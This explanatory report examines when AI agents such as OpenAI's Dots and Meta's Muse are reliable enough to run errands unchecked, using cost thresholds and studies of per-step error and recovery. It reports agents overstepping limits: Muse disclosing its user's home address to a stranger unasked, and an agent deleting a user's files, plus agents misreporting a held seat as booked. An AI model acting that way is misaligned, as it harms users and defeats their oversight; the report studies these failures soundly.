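# When AI agents will be reliable enough to run personal errands unsupervised

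## What does it mean to leave an errand to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment account, and chooses each action based on what it observed after the last one. An agent with a browser and a stored card can buy a plane ticket to Denver, while a chatbot can tell someone which airlines fly there. During 2026 large companies began offering agents to the general public, largely for errands. Errands are bounded tasks that people would otherwise do themselves and that have a result in the world, such as an order, a booking or a filed form. Even if an agent can do an errand, whether someone should hand it over and never check the result depends mostly on how often the agent gets things wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

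OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse make the question practical as of December 2026. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots that watch apartment listings, notice when a recent purchase has gone on sale, fill in website logins from a password manager and, in the US, check out through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Dots can also send email, and since December 2 they have come with OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription as well as the $100 one, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Muse does much the same and is free for most uses. According to *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel, negotiate on the user's behalf and pay with a one-time card number that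 hides the real one. Both agents need the user's approval for every purchase. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that Muse needs it even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

### How an agent carries out an errand

The agent reads the request and makes a plan. It takes an action, such as opening an airline's website, and uses the result to choose the next one. It repeats this loop until it judges that the errand is finished or that it is stuck, then reports to the user.

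It took a while for one product to combine both parts of the loop, looking and doing. OpenAI's *introducing chatgpt agent*, the July 2025 announcement of an earlier agent, describes two predecessors that each handled only one part. Operator could scroll, click and type on web pages but could not analyse anything in depth. Deep research could analyse and summarise but could not work a website's controls or reach anything behind a login. OpenAI combined the two to build the 2025 agent.

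A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into clicks and keystrokes, passes back a screenshot or the contents of the page, keeps track of the task, and decides when to stop or ask the user. A good model in a poor harness makes odd mistakes. For instance, if the harness takes a screenshot before the page has finished loading, the model chooses its next action from an outdated picture. The harness can also include safeguards. Muse shares its machine with a separate agent that Meta calls the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. When people talk about how reliable "the agent" is, they usually mean the model and the harness together. It makes sense to measure them that way because the user gets both.

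The other unit is the step, which is one action or decision within an errand that the agent could get wrong. One step can take several clicks. Typing a surname, for example, is a single step even if it takes a dozen keystrokes, because the finished name is either right or wrong.

### One flight, from request to receipt

Suppose a woman in Boston asks her agent to get her to Denver for her brother's wedding on Saturday, June 12, and home on Sunday, for under $400. This would take either a person or an agent perhaps 40 steps.

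Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book her a flight to Boston for a wedding on Saturday, with a budget of $400. The agent has to work out what the request leaves unsaid. It needs the time of the ceremony, which may be in her calendar or in an old email, because a flight that lands at noon is useless if the wedding is at eleven. It also has to settle whether the $400 includes the fee for a suitcase, and whether an airport an hour from Boston would do.

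Planning takes about three more decisions: which sites to search, whether to fly on Friday night or Saturday morning, and whether to ask her anything before starting. A mistake here is awkward because the agent can carry out every step of a bad plan correctly.

The agent then searches for flights, which takes around nine steps. It enters the airports, the dates and the number of passengers, and sets the filters. A common mistake is to choose the right day in the wrong month, since calendar widgets tend to open on the current month. The site may also block the agent. Amazon has blocked Muse's shopping attempts, saying the agent did not identify itself properly, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. An airline could do the same, and the agent would then have to find another seller or give up.

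Choosing a flight from the search results takes maybe six steps. The cheapest fare might involve a 35-minute connection in Chicago, exclude a cabin bag, or have a small "+1" beside the arrival time, meaning the plane lands the next day.

The passenger form adds nine. The name on the ticket has to match her identity document, but her email account may list her only as Kate. The form also covers her date of birth, phone number, seat, bag and loyalty number, and it may include a box for travel insurance that the airline has already ticked.

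Paying takes five steps, and errors here cost money. The agent needs to read the total again because the fare may have risen while it was filling in the form. If the page hangs after the agent presses the button, it has to check whether the purchase went through, because pressing again could buy her a second ticket.

The last four steps are finding the confirmation, comparing it with the request, putting the flight in her calendar and telling her. Even at this stage, an agent might report a booking when the airline has only put the seat on hold.

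Some of these errors are obvious when they happen. A declined card, for example, stops the errand, and the agent either fixes the problem or reports that it failed. But if the agent picks a ticket for the wrong month, the purchase still goes through and produces a valid receipt. The mistake is a nuisance if the user checks the receipt, but a user who doesn't check could miss the wedding they were traveling to.

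### Four degrees of supervision

How much of this reaches her depends on how closely she supervises, and there are roughly four degrees to choose from.

At the strict end, she approves every action. This arrangement has been tried longest with coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Claude Code Docs, *Choose a permission mode*). People tire of being asked. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week, 13.4% of sessions with Amazon's coding agent Kiro started with approvals switched off. Users approved 97.1% of the agent's requests for permission that week, but the figure alone doesn't show whether nearly every request was fine or people had stopped reading them. If booking a flight meant anything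 like 40 interruptions, she would be quicker booking it herself.

She can instead approve only the final commitment. The agent searches, fills in the forms, shows her the itinerary and price, and waits for a yes. Dots and Muse both handle purchases this way. TechSpot describes one of OpenAI's early testers, whose Dot spotted an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he agreed. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* makes the same distinction between letting an agent find a better internet deal and letting it sign the user up with a new provider.

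This arrangement is good but has two weaknesses. First, she can check only what the agent shows her. She will catch the wrong month if she reads the summary, but she won't see the nonstop flight that the agent failed to find. Second, the harmful act may come well before the checkout, or in an errand that has no checkout. TechSpot also reports that Muse, without asking its user, told someone on Facebook Marketplace where that user lived and suggested they come over. An approval screen for purchases would not prevent that. Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email, so the incident also suggests that a system can misjudge which actions are sensitive.

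Reviewing afterwards is looser still. The agent buys the ticket, and she checks the receipt or the log that evening. Both products support this. Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and a Dot's profile lists its finished tasks. How much a review protects her depends on whether the mistake can still be undone. If the airline cancels free of charge within a day, checking that evening is nearly as good as approving beforehand, but a review can't take back an email sent to the wrong person.

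Finally, she can use unsupervised delegation, which means she neither approves the agent's actions nor checks its result. She doesn't find out how the errand went until she gets to the airport. This report asks when agents will be reliable enough for this last arrangement, and answering that question with evidence about the other three causes a good deal of confusion.

An errand still counts as unsupervised if the agent asks the user for a missing fact, such as whether she wants a window or aisle seat, because she hasn't approved anything by answering. It also counts as unsupervised if she taps "approve" without reading, whatever the product calls it, or if only a second AI model reviews the errand. Claude Code's auto mode and Kiro's new feature both use a model to vet actions in the user's place. This may well prevent mistakes, but the reviewing model is part of the harness, so the user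 is trusting more software rather than checking the errand herself.

Both consumer products already allow this last degree for some tasks. Muse can complete tasks that Meta considers low-risk without sign-off, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. Users define what a Dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and the background research it does unasked is limited to read-only tools, which cannot send messages or control a browser. Such research is easier to leave unchecked because the worst likely outcome is a bad suggestion. Neither company lets its agent make purchases on its own.

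### Able is not the same as dependable

A demonstration shows that an agent can do an errand, but it gives little evidence of how often the agent will succeed. A user deciding whether to delegate an errand needs to know the success rate, the share of attempts that end as the user wanted.

An agent that gets a weekly grocery order right 90% of the time is an excellent assistant for a shopper who glances at the basket before paying. Most weeks she approves the order with one tap, and about one week in ten she fixes a mistake, such as the wrong milk. If she stops checking, she gets about five bad orders a year and doesn't find out which ones until they arrive. Unless the agent can tell her which orders to doubt, she can only catch the bad ones by checking every order, which is the chore she wanted to avoid. The agent is therefore useful under supervision but not reliable enough to work alone,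 at least if five bad deliveries a year bother her.

Her own experience will not settle the matter quickly either. If each order succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a 90% success rate will get ten orders in a row right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). So roughly a third of the people who try such an agent for ten weekly orders will see no mistakes and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that they can stop checking.

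"As the user wanted" is also a stricter test than "finished". If the groceries arrive but the agent has given the user's address to a stranger along the way, the attempt failed. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recounts that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then reported that it had deleted files from her Mac. That was a failure, whatever else the agent got done. The success rate counts deleted files and the wrong milk as one failure each, so it has to be read alongside the harm the failures do. Meta wrote at launch that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though it expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging.

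### Three errands

The rest of this report uses three errands as examples. Their step counts are illustrative, meant to make the arithmetic concrete, and other people might count the steps differently. The rough proportions between the counts are more reliable than the counts themselves.

The weekly grocery order has 30 steps. Most involve choosing the product and quantity for one item on the list, and the rest cover the delivery slot, the address, what the shop may substitute, and payment. The typical mistake is small and is noticed when the groceries arrive, within a day or two.

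The flight booking, with the 40 steps described above, is only slightly longer than the grocery order, but a single wrong step can ruin it. A ticket with the wrong date is worth very little, while a grocery order with one wrong item out of 24 still makes a dinner.

A personal tax return has 150 steps. The agent has to gather the forms from employers and banks, copy each figure into the right box, and answer many questions about dependants, deductions and where the taxpayer lived. Then it files the return under her name. She needs this done only once a year, so she has little chance to learn from experience how good the agent is at it. She may also not find out about a mistake until the tax authority writes to her, possibly years later.

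## How reliable must an agent be before it makes sense not to check its work?

A person with an agent can do an errand herself, have the agent do it and check the result, or have the agent do it and not check. The cheapest option on average depends on how often the agent succeeds and how much a mistake costs. The break-even success rate is the rate above which not checking is cheapest. With plausible costs, it is about 90% for the weekly groceries, 98.5% for the tax return and 99.4% for the flight.

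### Two thresholds

The calculation needs six quantities:

- S, the cost of doing the errand oneself, which is mostly time
- d, the cost of giving the agent its instructions
- c, the cost of checking the result
- L, the average loss from a failure that nobody notices in time
- R, the cost of repairing a failure that a check catches
- p, the agent's success rate

We assume for now that she never makes mistakes herself, that her checks catch every failure, and that she cares only about the average cost. We also assume that she already pays for the agent, so one more errand is free.

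Doing the errand herself costs S. Delegating and checking costs d + c + (1 − p)R, because she instructs the agent and checks its work every time, and repairs the result whenever the agent fails. Delegating without checking costs d + (1 − p)L.

Not checking therefore beats doing it herself when d + (1 − p)L is less than S, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − (S − d)/L

Not checking beats checking when (1 − p)L is less than c + (1 − p)R, which rearranges to:

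p > 1 − c/(L − R)

The agent must meet both thresholds, so the higher one is the break-even success rate. Here are the thresholds for the three errands, with illustrative dollar values.

| Errand | S | d | c | L | R | Not checking beats doing it oneself above | Not checking beats checking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries | $10 | $1 | $1 | $15 | $5 | 40% | 90% |
| Flight | $30 | $2 | $2.50 | $400 | $10 | 93% | 99.4% |
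| Tax return | $150 | $10 | $30 | $2,000 | $50 | 93% | 98.5% |

In all three cases, leaving an agent unchecked makes sense only if it costs less than checking its work. An agent that books 95% of flights correctly and saves an hour and a half is better than doing the job oneself, even unchecked. But an unchecked booking from that agent costs $22 on average ($2 for the instruction plus 5% of $400), while a checked one costs $5. With these values, a checked agent beats doing the errand oneself at any success rate, as long as mistakes cost little to fix. That is a fair assumption if the user spots a wrong date before paying, but not if she spots it a week later.

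The tax return has a lower threshold than the flight, even though a mistake costs five times as much, because checking a return costs twelve times as much as checking a booking. The more a check costs, the easier it is to justify skipping it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so it becomes rational for whoever deploys the agent to leave more and more work unverified. They also observe that the first AI products to catch on, such as chat and image generators, produced output that people could verify in seconds.

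Oddly, a better review screen means an agent must be more reliable before it makes sense to skip the check. If the screen cuts the flight check from eight minutes to thirty seconds, the break-even success rate rises from 99.4% to 99.96%. The agent is as good as before, but checking now takes so little time that it's hardly ever worth skipping.

Skipping the check can also lose her far more than it can save, because the most it can save is the cost of the check. With an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, she saves about $2.10 per flight by not checking. If she believes the agent is that good but it is right only 95% of the time, not checking costs her $17 per flight. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a threshold of the same form for an agent that must decide whether to act or ask a human. The threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of the human's labour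 to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. They also prove that consistently overestimating or underestimating the success rate adds to the cost. For the flight, overestimating it costs much more, so a user who isn't sure how good her agent is should check.

### Are the dollar values reasonable?

Most of these costs are time, so their dollar value depends on what an hour is worth. *The Value of Time in the United States* reports two experiments in which economists varied the prices and waiting times that the ride-hailing company Lyft offered its customers. Customers would pay about $19 to save an hour of waiting, or 75% of the average after-tax hourly wage. The University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money* gives the figure as $19.38, from 3.7 million users in 13 cities. This is a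 decent starting point, though waiting for a car isn't the same as filling in a form.

At that rate, the $10 for groceries is half an hour, the $30 for the flight is an hour and a half, and the $150 for the tax return is just under eight hours. The tax figure has some support from the IRS, the US tax authority, which estimates that people without business income spend an average of eight hours and $160 on a return, according to NTUF's *Individual Income Tax Compliance Burdens Ease for the New Filing Season* (2026). If the agent also saved her the $160, S would roughly double and doing the return herself would look worse. The 98.5% would not change, because S doesn't affect the choice between checking and not checking.

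Other sources price time higher. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists federal values of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities. NTUF uses $45.65, the average cost of private-sector labour. At that rate, an eight-minute flight check costs about $6, and the break-even reliability falls to 98.5% if nothing else changes. So people whose time is worth more can reasonably stop checking at a lower level of reliability.

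The cost of a check is the least certain of the values. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. Judgements took an average of six and a half to nine minutes, depending on which of three displays of the agent's work was used, or $2 to $3 at the Lyft rate. In a later experiment with a soft limit of five minutes, the average was just under four. The $2.50 for checking the flight fits the $2 to $3 range, but the study's questions were harder to check than one itinerary. That figure is reasonable if the check includes being interrupted, recalling the request and looking at a few alternatives. Someone who was going to open the confirmation email anyway needs almost no extra time to read the date, so her threshold is close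 to 100%.

### Checks that miss things

So far the checks have been perfect. Suppose instead that a check catches only a share q of the failures. A missed failure still costs L, so the condition for not checking becomes:

p > 1 − c/(q(L − R))

If checks miss half the failures, the reliability an agent needs before it makes sense to skip them falls from 99.4% to about 98.7% for the flight. It falls to 96.9% for the tax return and 80% for the groceries.

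It is realistic to assume that a person checking an agent's work will miss half of its errors. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognised that the agent's answer was wrong between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on the display. In an earlier round, the agent was supposed to put a pizza, garlic puffs and fries in one participant's online cart. The agent's log listed all three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Each round had only twelve participants.

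Programmers are no better at catching an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses for which they rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

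*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives an even bleaker estimate, from a model fitted to the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. Checking the AI's reading caught an estimated 9% of its errors and took about 107 seconds per case, compared with about 172 seconds for the clinician working alone. One clinician is a very small sample, and the standard was strict (a reading had to match the experts on all 14 conditions). Still, if flight checks were that poor, the checking threshold would drop to about 93%, the same as the threshold for doing it oneself.

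The threshold falls because checking has become less worthwhile, not because the agent is any safer unchecked. A user who stops checking at 98.7% reliability loses about $5 per flight to unnoticed failures, twice what she'd lose at 99.4%. She might do better to improve the check than to drop it.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the time it takes divided by the share of failures it catches. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. If twice the time catches twice the failures, the agent needs to be just as reliable as before to justify skipping the check. A thirty-second look at the few things that would ruin the trip (the date, the airports, the arrival time) may catch a large share of the worst failures, so leaving the agent unchecked has to be better than doing that quick check. The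 quick check only works if she looks in the right places. Several participants in the browser study checked whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere.

Checking may also get worse as agents improve. People in the coding study caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit what one person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If failures are rare enough, a user who checks every booking may get very little for the effort.

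A reviewer can also introduce an error by changing a correct booking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this in a formula for software that reads financial documents. Under that formula, review is worthwhile only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an item is still wrong after review. If 0.5% of flights were still wrong after review, she could stop checking once the agent was right about 98.9% of the time.

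She can also check only some of her bookings. If they all look equally risky, checking a random half gives a result halfway between checking all and checking none, so one of those is always at least as good, though checking half does show her how good the agent is. Checking only the doubtful ones is much better, if the agent can flag them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same overall reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a user who checks only what the agent flags, the relevant p is the success rate of the errands it doesn't flag.

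Within a single errand, it can also make sense to check only some of the agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which errors spread from one action to the next, so unreviewed actions become more harmful as they accumulate. When the expected harm from one action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers aren't based on data, but it gives a reason to require approval for a few key actions even when each one looks safe.

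### Do people's own mistakes lower the bar?

A common defence of imperfect agents is that people get things wrong too. If she would botch the errand herself a share h of the time, with the same loss L, then not checking beats doing it herself when:

p > 1 − h − (S − d)/L

Her own errors lower that threshold by the same amount. If she books the wrong flight once in a hundred times, the agent needs to be 92% reliable instead of 93%. But her errors don't affect the choice between checking and not checking, which determined the reliability required to skip checking. An agent can be more careful than its user and still be worth checking, just as a good accountant's work can be worth reviewing. Her tendency to make mistakes matters more when it makes her a poor checker.

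Tax returns are a good test because there are accuracy figures for human preparers. The IRS's *Quality Statistical Sample Review Results for SPEC Partners and Employees* covers two programmes in which volunteers prepare returns for free. In 2025 it estimated that 97.66% of the returns from one programme were accurate and 93.54% from the other, based on only 133 returns. Neither rate reaches 98.5%. TIGTA's *Expansion of Self-Correction for Electronic Filers and Other Improvements* (2020) reports that 9% of the 155.8 million individual returns filed in the 2019 season went to manual review for errors, which could be the taxpayer's, the preparer's or the IRS's own. Many people therefore already rely on returns that are less reliable than the formula requires of an unchecked agent. They may be careless, or most errors may cost much less than $2,000, in which case the 98.5% threshold is too strict.

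An agent's success rate depends heavily on how it does the task. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) reported that the best model got fewer than a third of its 51 test returns right. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) found that the best current model got 66% right when it worked out the return directly. When the same model turned the tax forms into a program and corrected it against a separate set of worked examples, it got every return right. The program does the checking that a person would otherwise have to pay for. But an agent with a true success rate of 94% would get all 51 right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on this test doesn't establish a true rate of 98.5%. Establishing that with the usual 95% confidence would take about 200 returns in a row without an error. The test also supplies all the taxpayer's information, which an agent on a real errand would first have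 to find.

### Rare disasters and weekly orders

The formulas treat a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a certain loss of $4, but many people would pay more than $4 to avoid that risk. If she would pay $8, she is in effect counting the loss as $800, which raises the flight threshold from 99.4% to 99.7%. The same doubling raises the tax return threshold from 98.5% to 99.2%. The grocery threshold needs no adjustment, since a $15 loss won't strain her finances. But if losing $400 would leave her unable to pay the rent, L should also include the consequences of the missed payment.

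Doing the same errand every week multiplies both the cost of checking and the cost of failures by 52, so the break-even success rate stays at 90%. At that rate, failed grocery orders cost about $78 a year if no one checks them. Checking costs $52 a year and fixing the bad orders costs another $26, which also adds up to $78.

Repetition does change how the failures feel. At 99%, well above the break-even, a weekly order still goes wrong about once every two years, and the chance of a year without a failure is only 59%. If she hands over ten different errands a week at the same 99%, something goes wrong about five times a year. If she would find that intolerable, L should include more than the harm of getting the wrong groceries, perhaps also the worry each failure causes about all her other errands.

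People can't measure an agent's success rate on rare errands from their own experience. Someone who books four flights a year through an agent exactly at the 99.4% threshold will have, on average, one ruined booking in about 40 years, so she has to rely on other people's measurements.

### Making failures cheaper

L is often easier to reduce than the agent's error rate. Suppose the airline charges no fee for changes until the day before the flight, and its check-in reminder helps her catch 80% of wrong bookings in time to fix them for $40 each. The average loss drops from $400 to $112, and the break-even success rate drops from 99.4% to 97.5%, so an agent that gets 98% of flights right is now reliable enough to leave unchecked.

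The reminder matters as much as the free change, because a user who doesn't check can't benefit from a right to cancel unless something else alerts her before it expires. Grocery mistakes do little harm partly because she sees them when she unpacks. If the shop also refunds wrong items readily, reducing the loss from $15 to $10, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. Once L is no more than the combined cost of a check and a repair, which is $6 for the groceries, checking isn't worthwhile at any success rate.

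Spending caps reduce the loss from rare, expensive failures. Suppose 99 of every 100 failed grocery orders cost $15 each, but in the other one the agent spends $1,000 at a fraudulent shop. That case raises the average loss to about $25 and the threshold to 95%. If she gives the agent a card with a $100 limit, the threshold falls back to about 91%. But a cap will occasionally block a legitimate order, and it limits only what the agent can spend. A $400 cap on the fare wouldn't keep her from missing the wedding, and a card limit wouldn't stop the agent from giving her address to a stranger.

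Protection also has to be cheap. Paying $40 more for a refundable fare just to avoid a $2.50 check is a bad buy. Free cancellation windows, refunds and caps help because they usually cost the user nothing. A refund lowers L only if she gets it, which depends on who legally bears the loss and how many hours she spends claiming it.

### Can anyone put a number on L?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how much harm an unnoticed failure will do. A bank can estimate this from its past losses, but a person booking a flight has no such record and has never experienced the worst outcomes. What counts as success also varies. One participant in the browser study asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of six, and decided that was good enough.

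The decision doesn't depend much on exactly where the line between success and failure is drawn. Counting small slips as failures raises the failure rate but lowers the average loss per failure, and the decision depends mainly on the product of the two. A rough estimate of L is often enough too. If L for the flight is between $200 and $800, the break-even success rate is between 98.7% and 99.7%. A 95% success rate is too low for any loss in that range and 99.9% is high enough for all of them, so the exact loss matters only for agents whose success rates fall between 98.7% and 99.7%.

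So she can sort errands by comparing the loss from an unnoticed failure with the trouble of checking, after subtracting the trouble of any repair she would face even if she caught the failure. If that loss is ten times as bad as checking, the agent needs to succeed about 90% of the time. If it is a hundred times as bad, the agent needs 99%, which is close to the 98% or more that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has remarked some tasks require. A thousand times as bad means 99.9%. Most people can tell a $10 loss from a $1,000 loss, even if they can't tell $300 from $500.

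The formula isn't useful for losses with no sensible upper limit, such as a private message sent to the wrong person or a home address given away, because it would require a perfect success rate. She would do better to keep approving those actions one by one, and it would help if the software marked them for her. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that an agent's requests for permission should show whether the action can be undone.

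## What does that demand of each step, and do errors really compound?

To complete the 40-step flight booking correctly 99.4% of the time, an agent must get each step right about 99.984% of the time, which allows one mistake in roughly 6,200 steps. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that one step's success doesn't depend on another's, and that any mistake ruins the booking. Real agents violate all three assumptions. They repair some of their mistakes, and their failures cluster in particular errands, so long errands often go better than the calculation predicts, though the accuracy required at each step is still very high.

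### Multiplying the steps

Call the per-step reliability p. It is the probability that the agent gets one step right, given that it got the earlier ones right. If p is the same throughout and the agent never repairs a mistake, an errand of N steps succeeds with probability:

success rate = p^N

So an agent that has to reach a target success rate T needs:

p = T^(1/N)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 74% of grocery orders, 67% of flight bookings and 22% of tax returns. At 99.9% per step, those figures would rise to 97%, 96% and 86%. The next table gives the per-step reliability that various targets require.

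| Target success rate | 10 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 99.54% |
| 90% | 98.95% | 99.65% | 99.74% | 99.93% |
| 99% | 99.90% | 99.97% | 99.975% | 99.993% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.997% | 99.9975% | 99.9993% |

For the three errands, the break-even success rates (before rounding) lead to these requirements:

| Errand | Steps | Break-even success rate | Per-step reliability needed | One mistake allowed in about |
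|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries | 30 | 90% | 99.65% | 285 steps |
| Flight | 40 | 99.4% | 99.984% | 6,200 steps |
| Tax return | 150 | 98.5% | 99.99% | 9,700 steps |

The flight has ten more steps than the grocery order, but its acceptable error rate per step is about one-twentieth as high because a wrong ticket costs so much more than the wrong milk. The tax return can fail more often than the flight, but it has almost four times as many steps, so it needs the highest reliability per step of the three. When the target success rate is high, the acceptable error rate per step is approximately the acceptable failure rate for the whole task divided by the number of steps. For the flight, that is 0.64% divided by 40, or 0.016%.

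In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can manage. The number of steps is N = ln(T)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right and T is the chance of completing them all. At 99% per step, an agent gets through 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it gets through 693. That improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test made of single questions, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer.

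All of these figures depend on how one counts the steps and which of them can spoil the result. If each of the 40 steps in booking the flight were counted as two, the agent would need 99.992% on each of the 80, even though the errand and the agent were the same. If only ten of the 40 could ruin the trip (the date, the airports, the name and so on), the agent would need 99.94% on those ten, and its accuracy on the rest wouldn't matter.

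### Repairing mistakes in time

An agent that notices a wrong date before it pays loses only a few seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a small model of this kind of recovery, in which a run is either clean, carrying an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03. A run carrying an error fails for good with probability 0.05, becomes clean again with probability r, and otherwise still carries the error. If the agent never repairs anything (r = 0), about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If r is 0.25, the figure is about 60%.

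The probabilities are illustrative. The effect is so large because, when r is 0.25, the agent is five times as likely to repair an error as to let it turn fatal, so only one error in six does lasting damage. That cuts the effective failure rate from 3% per step to about 0.5%, which gives the agent about a 61% chance of completing 100 steps (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61).

An agent that repaired five out of every six errors would need a per-step reliability of only 97.9% for the groceries, 99.90% for the flight and 99.94% for the tax return. That helps a lot with the groceries, but an error-prone agent can't rely on repairs for an errand that allows very few failures. If it made a mistake on 1% of its steps, it would have to repair 65% of those mistakes to be reliable enough for the groceries and 98.4% for the flight.

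The runs that "survive" also include some that end with an error still in place. On an errand that nobody checks, such a run is a failure, for example when the agent buys a ticket for the wrong month and gets a valid receipt. If only runs that end without an error count, the success rate without repairs is about 5% instead of 10%, and with repairs it is still about 60%.

Measured recovery rates are lower than five in six. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks, or 33%. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. An agent that recovers from a third of its errors can make 1.5 times as many as one that never recovers and still succeed as often. An agent that recovers from two-thirds can make three times as many. Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two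 steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

The longer an error stands, the less likely the agent is to fix it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents took over computer tasks at various points after a root-cause error. When they took over immediately after the error, they recovered in 48 of 619 cases. When they took over ten steps later, they recovered in 16 of 401, and after 25 steps in none of 180. Most of these cases involved weaker open models, but the two strongest models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, followed the same pattern. Together they recovered in 22 of 78 cases when they took over immediately and in none of nine after 25 steps. These rates are much lower than in *When to Intervene?*, probably because root-cause errors are harder to undo than the small slips an agent corrects as it works.

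In the flight booking, the agent enters the date at around step 10 and pays at around step 35. It has about 25 steps to notice that it entered the wrong month, but if it doesn't notice right away, it probably won't notice at all.

Attempts at repair don't always help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests by Kraishan (2026) in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. It also cites UndoBench, a test of recovery, in which simply retrying after a confirmation went missing duplicated the action in 53% of trials. An agent that retries a purchase when the payment page freezes could buy two tickets this way.

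### Does the risk stay constant?

The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate, which is why they have half-lives. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether the same is true of agents. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a human.

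A constant failure rate fitted about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. It implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, whereas with a constant rate it would have reached 80% on 19-minute tasks. Ord considered this difference within the noise and offered the constant rate as a starting point for others to improve on.

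In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted another researcher's analysis, which fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra number, k, that sets how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every AI model k came out below 1, typically around 0.6, and for humans it was about 0.37. A k of 0.6 means that the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed 35% of the time on two-hour tasks, rather than the 25% that a constant rate would give. The value of k matters even more for predicting which tasks an agent gets right 99% of the time.

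A falling failure rate doesn't prove that an agent gets safer once it has found the right site and understood the form. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord had already warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. In the first minute, the average risk is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks and the average risk per minute is down to 1.5%.

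*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this kind can tell these explanations apart, however well it is measured. Under the proof's assumptions, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within a task is at least 0.6, so the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but varied in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

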